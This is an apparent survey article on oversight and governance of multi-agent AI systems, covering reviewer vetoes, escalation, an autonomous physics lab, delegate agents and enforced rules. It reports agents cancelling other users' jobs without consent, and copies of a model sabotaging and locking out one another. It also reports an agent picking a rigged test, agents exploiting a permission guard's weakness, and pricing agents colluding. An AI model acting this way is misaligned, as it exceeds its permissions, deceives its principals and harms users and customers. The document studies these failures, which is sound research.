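| Compliant proposals improved to the best | 0 | 30 |
| Compliant but not the best, turned into violations | 0 | 5 |

With the extra options, Qwen stopped spoiling correct proposals, but it left 19 violations in place and made none of the permitted improvements. Mistral replaced every correct proposal. Neither model escalated, even though both were often wrong.

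How readily a model escalates seems to vary unpredictably. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive when it should. If a wrong action costs $c_w$ and asking for help costs $c_\ell$, an agent should ask whenever its chance of being right is below

$$1 - \frac{c_\ell}{c_w}$$

When a mistake is four times as bad as asking, an agent should act alone only if it has more than a 75% chance of being right. Of the eight models tested, some usually acted alone when their chance was only about 54%, while others usually escalated even at 90%. Size did not explain the difference. The larger of two Qwen models escalated more readily than the smaller one, but the larger of two GPT-5 models escalated less readily. Telling GPT-5-mini how bad a mistake was compared with asking, and letting it reason more, raised its share of right choices from 64.7% to 87.1%. Instructions can therefore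 help, but a designer has to measure the result for each model.

The rules should also specify who receives an escalated case. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (2025) describes a medical system in which agents pass cases to a higher tier, which may send them back with feedback. The rules should also specify what happens while a case is pending. In Ali's test, the original proposal stayed in force, which is reasonable for a routine choice but not, for example, for a possibly fatal dose of a drug.

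### Stronger reviewers and unreliable checks

Both of Ali's models are small, and Qwen ran with its reasoning turned off. Broad authority is much less dangerous with better reviewers. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026), six current models reviewed short programs, explained any fault and proposed a fix. With the benchmark's faulty labels corrected, the models rejected 5.9% of correct programs, and 35 of the 121 fixes they proposed for these programs failed the tests or did not run. Automatically applying every fix would therefore have broken about 1.7% of correct programs, whereas Ali's reviewers spoiled 88.5% of correct policies. When the models rejected buggy programs, 93.1% of their fixes passed the tests. At these rates, applying every fix would repair more programs than it broke once roughly 2% of the programs had bugs.

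A gate for code can run the proposed fix instead of relying on the reviewer's opinion. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), the study that Farrag repeated, runs the fix to decide whether a rejection should stand. But Farrag found that the study's published verification code defined the tests for one benchmark without ever running them, so every program that loaded passed, including 252 labelled as buggy. A gate with this fault gives no protection, even though its records look normal. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) applies a gate to approvals too. Models may propose checks and audit the evidence, but no model can directly award a pass.

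The choice of reviewing model also matters. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026), one model correctly solved 52 of 100 competition problems in mathematics. When the same model reviewed its own solutions, it rejected 18 of the 52 correct ones. A reviewer from another model family rejected only one of them, and its criticisms raised the final score to 64.

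Self-review still raised the score to 58, because the solver ignored 15 of the 18 mistaken rejections. The three answers it changed all became wrong. If it had been required to change all 18 and they had all become wrong, the score would have fallen to 43. A reviewer that seems harmless when its verdicts are advisory can therefore do serious damage when they are binding.

### When advice is too weak and a veto too strong

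Giving reviewers no authority also has a drawback, because agents can ignore good advice. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared two arrangements on 4,181 mathematics problems. Correct and useful criticism changed the next answer 33.6% of the time in a pipeline with a separate reviewer, and 93.5% of the time in a group of three agents that all had to approve a shared answer. The pipeline's reviewer was more often right when it gave a warning (86% against 64%), but the group solved more problems (89.2% against 85.2%), using about 50% more tokens. Making the solver acknowledge each criticism lowered accuracy.

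In *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026) had teams write market reports on 43 laptops, once with a manager that could order revisions and once with one that could only comment. The first drafts were much the same. When ordered to revise, writers mostly kept the draft and added words such as "may" and "could". Reports from teams whose manager could order revisions scored slightly lower for usefulness, 4.62 out of 5 against 4.72, and used 51.5% more tokens. Two human readers showed no clear preference, so the loss in quality is uncertain, but there was no sign of a gain to justify the extra tokens. Agachan and colleagues recommend that revisions be triggered by a failed check instead of the manager's opinion, which is close to an evidence gate.

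*Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (2026) defines a veto as the power to refuse or prevent an action along a particular path. *AuthorityLens* (2026) describes how some coding tools now place a reviewing model between an agent and its actions. The reviewer's veto fails if the agent can reach the same result by a path that avoids the reviewer.

The other weakness is that a veto can block everything without anyone noticing. In Xu, Zheng and Han (2026), *Viva La Vida*, three models had to unanimously approve any claimed solution to an open problem. The software counted a failed or unreadable review as a "no", which happened in 10 of 12 votes and made approval impossible. The operators saw only what looked like normal rejections. But requiring more than one approval was sensible, since one model approved three claimed solutions that another rejected. If the software recorded a failed review as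 an abstention, kept the claim blocked and alerted someone, it would preserve this protection and make the fault visible.

### A laboratory that rejected a favourable result

In a physics laboratory at the Institute of Science Tokyo, agents had the power to reject each other's ideas, demand checks and withhold conclusions. *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (Mansouri, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) describes one complete study there on nitrogen-vacancy centres, defects in diamond whose spin (a quantum property) responds to microwave pulses and can be read with light. People assembled the apparatus and set the safety limits, while agents chose the question, developed the theory, ran the experiment and judged the result.

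| Agent | Model | Task and powers |
|---|---|---|
| Proposers | GPT-5.6 | Suggest questions without seeing one another's |
| Principal investigator | GPT-6 | Develops the theory; accepts or rejects questions, designs and results |
| Computational researcher | GPT-6 Astra | Checks the theory separately |
| Experimentalist | Claude Fable 5 | Writes the control software and takes measurements |
| Manager | Claude Opus 5 | Passes documents between agents and suggests changes of plan |

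A safety agent also had to approve an experiment before it could start. *Agentic AI for Scientific Reasoning in Autonomous Quantum Sensing Experiments* (2026) describes a similar laboratory that gives this job to fixed software. This is safer for limits as simple as a maximum voltage, because the software cannot be persuaded to ignore them.

The principal investigator rejected 75 proposals over about 30 hours. The proposers worked separately but kept returning to the same ideas, which accounted for 52 of 56 new proposals. The manager then banned those ideas, and the next nine proposals explored seven new directions. The question that succeeded came from a rejected proposal that new proposers had revised using the principal investigator's criticism. So the written reasons for a rejection were useful as well as the rejection itself.

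The proposal had shown that $8L^2+6L+1$ calibration measurements are enough to predict how a large group of spins will respond to any sequence of up to $L$ pulses that differ only in phase. The principal investigator proved that the minimum is $L^2+1$, which for three pulses reduces the number from 91 to 10. The computational researcher then reconstructed the calculation and obtained 26 for five pulses and 37 for six, as the formula predicts.

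The principal investigator rejected the first design for an experiment to test a new theory. Ordinary interpolation from the planned measurements could also have predicted the result, so success would not have favoured the theory. In the revised design, the theory predicted a clear signal and interpolation predicted none.

Before the measurements began, the principal investigator fixed ten criteria for accuracy and a set of controls. Any run that failed a control would count as inconclusive, however well it matched the theory. The first run met all ten criteria but failed two controls, which checked that shifting the phase of every pulse equally left the signal unchanged. The experimentalist found that the signal had risen by 7.6% during the morning and jumped another 2.9% at 11:48, when someone switched on the room lights. Two programs had alternated every ten minutes, so they had measured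 the drifting signal at different times.

The principal investigator kept the verdict of "inconclusive", and the agents changed the procedure without relaxing the criteria. Switching programs every 30 seconds still failed the controls in a short trial, but combining the measurements in one program worked. A new six-hour run then passed every test. Its signal was 40.0 ± 0.4 thousandths of a weighted photon count per shot, against a prediction of 39.7 ± 1.3.

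The rule on controls worked much like an evidence gate, since a favourable result counted as support only if it came with a record that passed fixed tests. But the principal investigator had written those tests, proved the theory and judged the outcome. An agent that does all three could relax the tests to save its theory, so it would be better for another agent to do at least one of these tasks.

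### How far one success goes

The study shows that agents can reject a result that favours their own theory, find the fault and repeat the experiment, but it gives little idea of how often they would. If agents in a laboratory did this in only one study out of five, there would still be a one-in-five chance of their doing it in the first study anyone read about.

Larger samples are less encouraging. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 25,000 runs of research agents on older models. The agents revised a belief after contrary evidence in only 26% of runs and ignored evidence they had gathered in 68%. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), nine agents made 105 attempts at open research problems, and every attempt was incomplete or fell short of the scientists' standard, partly because agents checked their own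 work too leniently.

The agents in the physics laboratory may have done better because their models were newer or because their rules forced them to take failed controls seriously. Ríos-García and colleagues found that the model mattered far more than the software around it, but they compared only two simple setups for single agents. Mansouri and colleagues did not test the same models without the power to reject work, so their study cannot separate the two explanations either.

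Changing the evidence and running the agents again would be more informative. Zhang and Li (2026) did this in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* with questions about single-cell data. Agents running Claude models answered 95% of the questions correctly with the data and 83% without it. Only 41% of their answers were correct and also responded properly when the researchers removed or reversed the evidence.

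The laboratory's two main runs were an accidental version of this test, and the verdict did change with the controls. Researchers could repeat it deliberately by giving the principal investigator a series of laboratory reports with a failed control or a reversed result and counting how often its verdict changes accordingly. They would need only the existing data, which Mansouri and colleagues provide on request.

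## Agents that act for different people

The agents in the physics laboratory could reject one another's work, but they all served the same people. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. When the agents in a group have different principals, they have to settle conflicts of interest as well as find the right answers.

Suppose four developers each want a software fix in the next release, and each has an agent. Testing all four fixes takes 130 minutes on a shared machine, but the release closes in 105 minutes. The best plan drops the least urgent fix, which Owen wants for a tutorial due later in the month. The agents could agree on all these facts and still disagree about what to do, because Owen told his agent to get his fix in. More evidence wouldn't resolve that disagreement. A vote would produce a decision, but the jury theorem gives no reason to trust it, because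 the theorem applies to questions with a right answer and this one is partly about whose wishes should take priority.

### One agent for everyone or one for each person

This release is one of 77 scenarios that Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, used to compare a single agent serving every user with a team in which each user has a separate agent. The scenarios come from four settings:

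- **Computing budget:** 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight budget that is too small for all their jobs.
- **Merge queue:** four developers compete for testing time before a release, as in Owen's case.
- **Clinic:** urgent patients need appointments on a full calendar, so an agent has to move a routine patient and rebook them.
- **Group orders:** 4 to 16 people share a food order or a booking, and one of them has a special request, such as ordering only a side dish.

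The table gives the results for teams whose agents could message one another.

| Setting | Measure | Opus 5: one agent / team | Sonnet 5: one agent / team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% / 30% | 32% / 12% |
| Merge queue | Value of merged fixes, as a share of the best possible | 92% / 81% | 93% / 78% |
| Clinic | Urgent patient seen in time and routine patient rebooked | 84% / 71% | 74% / 65% |
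| Group orders | Special request honoured | One agent about twice as often | One agent about twice as often |

Without messages, the teams almost completely failed in the computing and group-order settings. In the clinic, however, Opus 5 teams did better without messages (81.0%) than with them (69.5%), probably because the agents could still read shared patient notes. Paliskara and colleagues are releasing 74 of the scenarios, all except the merge queue, as a benchmark called MAMUBench.

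A single agent sees every user's request, so part of its advantage is that it avoids the hidden-profile problem. The clinic results give some idea of how large that part is. GPT-5.6 Sol's teams were 4 points behind the single agent when each patient gave all the urgent facts in one call, and 36 points behind when the facts arrived over several calls. For Opus 5, the gaps were 12 and 14 points, so scattered facts explain little of its teams' loss. The comparison did not include a team of separate agents that all served one person, so it can't show how much of the remaining gap comes from agents serving different people.

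### Stalling, overriding and unsupported claims

Teams of agents shared a computing budget overnight, and nobody was responsible for deciding which jobs mattered most. In teams of 4, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents and 82% of GPT-5.6 Sol agents took some action. In teams of 16, only 10% and 25% did.

GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this kind of interference usually scored higher, because the score counts the total value of finished work. It doesn't account for the researchers whose jobs were cancelled, who may object. The single agent's high scores have the same limitation, since they depend partly on dropping people like Owen.

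Opus 5 made the opposite mistake in the clinic. Most of the urgent patients it failed got an appointment on a later day because their agents would not move another patient's routine visit.

In the group orders, at least one agent overrode the special request in 65 to 77% of team runs, depending on the model. Agents also made claims about people with no basis in anything they had seen, in 58% of Opus 5 runs and 53% of Sonnet 5 runs. A Claude model identified these claims, and nobody compared its judgments with human ones. Paliskara and colleagues could not establish that either fault caused the poor results. Timing looks like a better explanation. The agent that placed the order was sent the request in at least 94% of runs but received it before ordering in only 47 to 67%. The group honoured the request in 56 to 68% of the runs where it arrived in time and in 19 to 36% of the others.

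### Remedies that worked in one setting and failed in another

For the computing budget, adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own helped Claude teams of every size, even when the lead could only give advice. When the lead was also instructed to rank jobs strictly by value for the resources they used, teams of four and eight did better than the single agent.

In the hardest merge-queue scenario, adding a lead without such guidance lowered the Opus 5 teams' score from 65% of the best possible value to 38%. Teams with a lead reached 95% when everyone also received the release manager's order of priority and the lead began by dropping the last fix on the list. The list seems to have mattered more than the lead, since Opus 5 agents with the list and no lead reached 97%. Each figure comes from only about five runs, and the single agent, which scored 79%, never saw the list. The result still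 makes sense, because the release manager had authority over all four fixes and had already decided whose could wait. None of the four agents was entitled to make that decision.

Letting only a lead place the group order made little difference when Paliskara and colleagues reran team runs that had failed. With Opus 5, 47.4% of these reruns honoured the request, compared with 45.5% when nothing was changed. When software blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, the figure rose to 73.1% for Opus 5, and from 30.3% to 62.3% for Sonnet 5. Written rules against overriding others and ordering early helped less, and agents continued to override others.

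Written instructions were enough in the clinic. Agents were instructed not to offer urgent patients an alternative to a same-day visit, to act on information from other callers such as relatives, and to book before ending the call. Success rose to 95.3% for Opus 5 and 91.8% for Sonnet 5, well above the single agent's results in the table. The instructions worked because the clinic's agents mostly had the information and access they needed, whereas an agent can't follow an instruction to respect a message it hasn't received.

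### When the instructions are incompatible

These settings all allowed a reasonable compromise. Anthropic tested a case that didn't, by telling three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work.

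How the conflict ended depended on the model. Across 120 runs per model, most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent locking the others out or with no settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, though in some of these an agent had first won by force and then given control back. The agents often apologised, cleaned up the damage and asked for a person to intervene.

In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents instead held a contest to see which version of the program performed best. The agent working in Rust looked for a test that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the other two gave up the tasks their users had set. This was better than sabotage, but no user had agreed to the contest. The choice of language belonged to whoever was responsible for the program, so asking that person would have been better.

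### Habermolt

Owen can check whether his fix is in the release, but it is harder to tell whether an agent has represented someone well in a political discussion. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform where agents deliberate for their users. The platform had 159 agents and 140 deliberations at the time of the paper.

An agent on Habermolt interviews its user about their views and keeps written notes. It looks through the open deliberations at intervals the user sets, joins those where it judges its notes sufficient, and writes a short opinion on the user's behalf. The user may not know that the deliberation exists. Users can also send their agent to a particular deliberation, in which case it first interviews them on the topic.

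Each agent can read all the opinions and propose a statement for the whole group, and each ranks the proposed statements, but the agents don't argue with one another. A voting rule called the Schulze method picks the winner by comparing the statements in pairs. If an agent adds a statement later, the platform places it in the middle of everyone else's ranking until their agents next visit, and recalculates the winner. Users can change anything their agent has written, and a weekly email shows them one recent action that a model flags as likely to misrepresent them.

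### How faithful the delegates are

Low and colleagues cite a demanding definition of faithful representation, under which the group must reach the outcome it would have reached if the people themselves had taken part. Testing this would mean repeating each deliberation with the users. They instead used an easier test, measuring how similar the opinions within a deliberation were to one another. On a scale where 1 means the same, similarity averaged 0.745 for opinions that agents wrote from their notes and 0.649 for opinions that followed an interview on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes began with the words "Technical safety governance is".

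The size of the difference is uncertain because only 33 opinions followed a topic interview, and people who complete one may already have more distinctive views. Longer notes did not make opinions more distinctive. The model seems to use its own view where the notes contain too little about the user.

As in a vote, errors that the delegates share do more harm than independent ones. If 54 delegates each misjudge their user's view by about 10 points on a 100-point scale, the group's average will typically be off by only $10/\sqrt{54} \approx 1.4$ points if the errors are independent, but by about 10 points if they are all in the same direction.

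Corrections could reduce the problem, but of the 91 users whose agents had submitted opinions through the platform's own system, only 8 had ever revised one. The rest may have been satisfied with the opinions or may never have read them. Several users who asked for changes wanted weaker claims, such as calling AI "supporting" infrastructure where the agent had written "essential". Agents probably overstate users' views partly because the platform's instructions forbid them to hedge. Low and colleagues also could not tell whether users who revised an opinion were correcting the agent or had changed their minds. Correcting the notes also does not change what the agent has already written in other deliberations.

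The winning statements were also hard to evaluate. In a comparison of ten ways to produce a statement, two judging models rated Habermolt's statement the most representative but gave it only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for being specific enough to act on. A statement from a single model asked to "be specific" scored 3.9 and 2.9. The judges disagreed about whether that statement represented the users, preferring it to a baseline in 26% and 87% of comparisons. Both judges relied on the agents' notes and opinions, so neither could detect a mistake in the notes.

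Comparing a delegate's predictions with its user's actual choices is a better test. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, trained models on Brazilians' choices between policy proposals from the two main candidates in the 2022 election, then had them predict choices they had not seen. The models were more accurate than a rule that assumed people always prefer their own side's proposals. This shows that a delegate can learn more about someone than which party they support, though predicting a choice between two proposals is much easier than speaking for someone in an open discussion.

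Agents that know only a person's general characteristics do worse. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) finds that such agents do not reliably reproduce the opinions of the population they are meant to represent. According to *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026), groups of language models start a discussion with about a third of the diversity of views that human groups have. An interview gives a delegate more information about the person, but the Habermolt results suggest that the interview has to cover the topic under discussion.

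### Unequal influence

Even faithful delegates may not have equal influence. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, ran 5,947 discussions in which agents for simulated people divided a budget among four AI safety priorities. If a person wanted shares $p_i$ and the group chose $g_i$, both in percent, their similarity was

$$100-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{4}|p_i-g_i|$$

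For example, someone who wanted a 40–30–20–10 split and got four equal shares would score 80.

The final budget was closer to a person's wishes if they had told their agent to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state exact figures. Exaggerating the figures helped less than giving honest ones. Agents that spoke later and agents running Claude Opus 5 had more influence. A designer can rotate the speaking order and limit message length, but equalising the models is harder when people choose and pay for their own.

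Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) found a similar advantage with real goods. For a week, agents bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees without asking them to approve any deal. In parallel versions of the market, some people had the stronger model Opus 4.5 and others the weaker Haiku 4.5. The median price was $12, and for the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. People rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically. Of 28 people who had Opus in one version and Haiku in another, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

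This is a good reason not to rely on users to notice a poor delegate. Someone can at least compare the price in a bad bargain with other prices, but there is much less to compare when a delegate gives up a point too easily in a discussion.

### The case for delegating, and the case against

The main argument for delegates is that people have little time. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* points out that most decisions affecting people are made in their absence, and that a human representative can't attend every discussion or know every nuance of their views. Anthis and colleagues add that agents could discuss technical subjects that people would need a lot of training to discuss, or confidential information that a company or government can't show the public. But a user who can't see that information can't judge whether the delegate used it well.

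Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, find that a single agent serving several users falters when they want conflicting things, and protects their privacy less well as a conversation continues. People also seem to like having their own representative. Anthis and colleagues had 746 people try three ways of setting a budget. On a 10-point scale, people gave an average of 7.6 to joining a discussion with AI agents themselves, 6.9 to sending a delegate, and 6.1 to giving their views to a single AI. The researchers report that delegates closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and taking part directly, as measured by a questionnaire. On the 10-point scale, delegates closed a little over half of the gap.

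Participants mostly agreed that their delegates had represented them accurately, but they still preferred taking part directly. Differences in perceived accuracy explained almost none of this preference, so a more accurate delegate might not satisfy them. One participant complained of having "no agency in the discussion", and another felt that their agent had been "steamrolled".

A related objection is that users who sign up for Habermolt agree to be represented in general, but not necessarily on questions they have never heard of. The platform could ask them before each deliberation, but this would take some of the attention that delegation is supposed to save. A reasonable compromise would be to let agents act alone on minor questions and require an interview with the user for important ones, which would also reduce drift from the user's views. Agents can already answer that they have no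 clear position, and they should probably do so more often.

In *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection, which would apply even if an agent represented a person perfectly. They argue that citizens' assemblies are valuable partly because participants practise abilities that democracy needs, such as examining their own values, listening and tolerating conflict. They compare these abilities to muscles, which weaken without use, and classify agents that exchange arguments on people's behalf as a substitute for this practice.

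The budget experiment partly answers this objection. People who took part directly changed their own allocations by an average of 15.4 percentage points, and people with delegates changed theirs by 13.9, so those with delegates still reconsidered their views. But a changed budget is weak evidence of learning, and nobody in the experiment practised listening to another human. A stronger reply is that most people never get a place in a citizens' assembly, so a delegate often replaces no deliberation. This reply fails if governments start using delegates as a cheap alternative to assemblies.

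### Public decisions

No public body appears to have let agent delegates take part in a binding decision. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Artificial intelligence can strengthen citizen participation* (2026) summarises a study with the OECD of 50 cases in 22 countries. It lists nine uses of AI, including translation, moderation, simulation and comment analysis, but no delegates that speak or vote for particular citizens. Washington, D.C. adopted the Deliberation.io platform in 2025 to support discussion among the public, not to replace participants with agents.

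Project Deal came closer to a binding decision, since people actually exchanged the goods their agents had traded. But all 69 employees had volunteered, and Anthropic had given each of them $100 to spend. A public decision also binds people who never agreed to use a delegate or to let other people's delegates decide for them.

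## Constitutions and enforced rules for groups of agents

A company that owns all the agents in a group can decide what rules they follow, but no one can do this when agents with different owners work together on the open internet. A rule in one agent's instructions does not bind the others. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes that such agents make their own working rules, while software carries out the rules and people judge disputes. The design assumes that rules built into software work better than rules in a prompt, but experiments on that question have produced conflicting results.

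### Agents legislate, software executes, people judge

Ruan and Zhang worry about groups of agents that plan, carry out and evaluate their own work where no outsider can follow it. The agents' reasoning is hard to inspect, so AgentCity requires them to express its result as a smart contract, which is a program on a public blockchain. Many computers keep copies of this ledger so that no single party can rewrite it. Anyone can read the contract, and it runs as written. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) had outlined the same separation of powers a month earlier.

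People write two kinds of contract that agents cannot change. Foundational contracts set the economy's purpose and hard limits, and procedural contracts set how agents make rules, do the work and settle disputes. Agents write only the operational contracts, which divide a goal into tasks and give each task a budget, a deadline and a quality standard. In Ostrom's terms, agents have only operational power.

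Four clerk agents run the procedure but cannot vote. The Registrar links every agent to its owner, the Speaker runs debates, the Regulator supplies evidence, and the Codifier turns decisions into contracts. A proposal becomes an enforced rule in six steps:

1. An agent submits a plan for dividing a goal into tasks, with at least five sponsors.
2. The Regulator publishes performance data. The agents take a straw poll and then discuss the plan for up to three rounds, speaking in random order.
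3. Each agent ranks all the options, and the option that wins the most head-to-head comparisons passes if at least 60% of agents took part.
4. Software checks the plan against the constitution, including its budget and whether agents with the necessary abilities exist.
5. The Codifier enters the approved values in a contract template.
6. Software compares every value in the contract with the proposal and rejects any mismatch.

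If a task is still too large for one agent, the procedure starts again for its parts. Agents then bid for the finished tasks. With the default settings, a bid's score is

$$0.6\,\rho m + 0.4\left(1-\frac{p}{b}\right)$$

where $\rho$ is the agent's reputation, $m$ is how well its abilities match the task, $p$ is its price and $b$ is the task's budget. Suppose two agents both match a task perfectly. One has a reputation of 0.9 and asks for 90% of the budget, which gives it a score of 0.58. A newcomer starts with a reputation of 0.5 and would have to ask for only 30% of the budget to draw level. As in Research City, early winners may keep an advantage for a long time.

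Although the powers are separate, the same agent can hold more than one of them. It can vote on a task's budget and later bid for the same task. Since the score depends on price relative to budget, doubling the budget lets every bidder double its price without losing points. The funders' overall limit restricts how far budgets can rise, but below that limit the agents share an interest in generous budgets and easy standards.

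### Where people come in

No person approves anything during normal work. People intervene through an Override Panel of at least five members, which can freeze an agent, order sanctions and amend the constitution. Members may not judge cases that involve their own agents. When an agent breaks a rule, its owner loses part of a deposit.

The deposit also makes it expensive for an owner to register many agents, each with its own vote. To catch voting blocs, software searches for agents with suspiciously similar rankings. Ruan and Zhang calculate that it would almost certainly detect five identical ballots when there are many options. They assume that honest agents' rankings are unrelated, but honest copies of one model will often rank options alike. The software would either raise constant false alarms or need a threshold so high that it missed a careful bloc.

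The clerks are another weak point. Ruan and Zhang assume all four are trustworthy and leave compromised clerks to later work. Yet the Regulator chooses the evidence that agents see before they vote, and that choice could influence the outcome more than many votes. If most of the agents turn hostile and the human panel also fails, the design has no further defence.

### A planned experiment with conditions for failure

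AgentCity is still almost entirely a design. Ruan and Zhang have run only pilot studies with five agents and mock contracts, which they report showed that the experiment is feasible. The main experiment, in progress when they published, puts 200 agents in an economy with a shared pool of resources for 200 rounds. It compares four arrangements: no rules, rules in prompts, rules in contracts, and contracts combined with payments and a simulated human panel. Halfway through, the researchers add 15 hostile agents, remove 20 of the most reputable ones and declare one finished piece of work defective.

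The researchers also stated in advance which results would count against their claims. They predict, for example, that the full system will complete more than 80% of its projects and that agents without rules will complete fewer than 40%. If the agents without rules complete more than 60%, the researchers will conclude that governance was unnecessary. An experiment of this kind cannot show how real owners would respond to losing money, because a fixed program stands in for the panel.

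### One confidential file and six sets of rules

*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026), the first study from a research programme called POLIS, has already made a comparison similar to the one in that plan between prompts and contracts. In the study, an agent at an organisation called Alpha has a confidential file and needs a specialist. It can use Alpha's own specialist or one at another organisation, Beta, but it may not send the file to Beta without approval or an authorised clean-up. Sending the file to Beta earned 10 points without approval and 9 with it. Using Alpha's specialist earned 10, 8, 5 or 2 points, depending on the scenario.

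Without any rule, agents broke the restriction in none of the episodes where Alpha's specialist earned 10 and in 20.8% of those where it earned 2. Four models went through the same 96 scenarios under each set of rules, which makes 384 episodes per row:

| Rules | Episodes with a violation | Tasks finished within the rules |
|---|---|---|
| No institution | 46 | 332 |
| Brief prompt | 27 | 349 |
| Detailed prompt | 0 | 365 |
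| Detailed prompt with the file's original permission | 7 | 359 |
| Guard that trusts editable permissions | 22 | 358 |
| Guard that traces permissions to their origin | 0 | 367 |

A guard here is software that checks each action against a record and can block it. Like an evidence gate, it depends on that record being accurate. All 22 violations under the first guard came from scenarios in which the editable permission could stop matching the original one. Abdullah X designed these scenarios to expose that weakness, so the total does not indicate how common it would be in practice. The violations do show that some agents will exploit the weakness without being told to look for it. DeepSeek V3.2 committed 18 of them, and two of the four models committed none.

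### Two different zeros

With the detailed prompt, agents never attempted a forbidden transfer. With the guard that traced permissions, agents attempted forbidden transfers in 51 episodes, and the software blocked every attempt. In 44 of those episodes the agent then chose another action and finished within the rules, while in the other seven it didn't finish.

An operator who relies on the prompt therefore has no protection if a new model is less likely to follow the instruction, while one who relies on the guard has to cover every way a file can leave. If one attempt in ten used a route that the guard did not cover, about five of the 51 episodes would end in a violation.

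In a separate test with reworded tasks, the violation rate was 1.7% with the detailed prompt and still zero with the guard. Even 384 episodes without a violation are compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%, which would be a serious problem for an organisation that handles a million files.

A drawback of the detailed prompt was that it told agents to use Alpha's specialist whenever one was available, even when that earned 2 points and asking for approval would have earned 9. This probably explains why agents with the prompt averaged 6.2 points and agents with the guard averaged 6.8, after small deductions for delays and approvals.

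The table doesn't show whether prompts or guards are better in general, because agents with the detailed prompt were told which changes to a file leave the restriction in place, while agents under the weaker guard learned only which permission the guard would check. The study didn't combine the detailed prompt with the better guard, although the two should work well together.

Only one agent made decisions in these episodes. The specialists were part of the simulated environment, and the episode ended when the agent handed the task to one of them. The study therefore didn't test whether a second agent would respect a restriction it had learned about only from the first. In a real group, the prompt would have to reach every agent that handles the file.

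### A market where a written ban failed

Written rules did much worse in a simulated market. In *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), two agents ran competing firms that each chose how much of two products to make. Prices fell as total output rose. The firms could keep prices high if each left one product to the other, and they often did this when there were no rules.

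Some firms received a written notice that prohibited coordination, market division and holding back output. Others were subject to a program that watched the public market data and could issue a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profits, and finally a suspension. A firm that changed its behaviour could return to good standing. There were 90 runs under each arrangement:

| | No governance | Written ban | Enforced rules |
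|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The difference between the first two columns is small enough to be chance. Enforcement reduced collusion in all six combinations of models. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain this with a condition for deterrence. If $p$ is the chance that collusion leads to a penalty, $S$ the expected loss from that penalty and $\Delta\pi$ the extra profit from colluding, a firm has no reason to collude when

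$$pS \ge \Delta\pi$$

For example, if collusion adds $200 and a penalty costs $500, collusion must be penalized at least 40% of the time to offset the gain. The threat alone was not enough in these markets. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs and issued 427 fines.

The size of the benefit to customers is unclear. The researchers measured collusion by how far firms specialised and how concentrated each market was, the same two things the program penalised. A firm could improve on both measures and still charge high prices. Total profit fell by only 16%, and some of the drop came from the fines. The enforcement notices also advised firms to diversify their products, which the written ban did not do, so this advice may account for part of the effect.

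### Good agents for each firm, a bad result for customers

Anthropic ran a simpler pricing game in which three to eight agents with equal costs sold goods, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct communication, they still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public list. The agreements are much clearer evidence of collusion than the matching prices, because sellers with equal costs would also charge the same price if they competed hard.

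These markets are a problem for the theory behind AgentCity. Ruan and Zhang expect that if each agent is accountable to its owner, and most owners are reasonable, the group will serve people's interests. But the pricing agents did what their firms wanted, and customers would have paid higher prices as a result. An owner who profits from collusion has no reason to correct the agent unless the rules protect people outside the economy and somebody enforces them against the owner. AgentCity's human-written constitution could include such protection.

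### Why written rules worked in one study and failed in the other

Under the detailed prompt in POLIS, agents had to give up very little, because they could get approval for one point. In the market, obeying the ban meant giving up profit round after round, while the agents' main instruction was to maximise long-run profit. Even the ban included an instruction for each firm to set the quantities that maximised its profit.

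The POLIS rule was also easier to apply, because an agent can tell whether it is about to send a file to another organisation. It is much harder to tell whether a firm specialises too much, since a firm that makes one product more cheaply should produce more of it even under fair competition. General rules helped only partly in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, a 2026 study that put them in the prompt but withheld the facts agents needed to apply them. Violations fell from 95.3% to 40.7% of risky cases.

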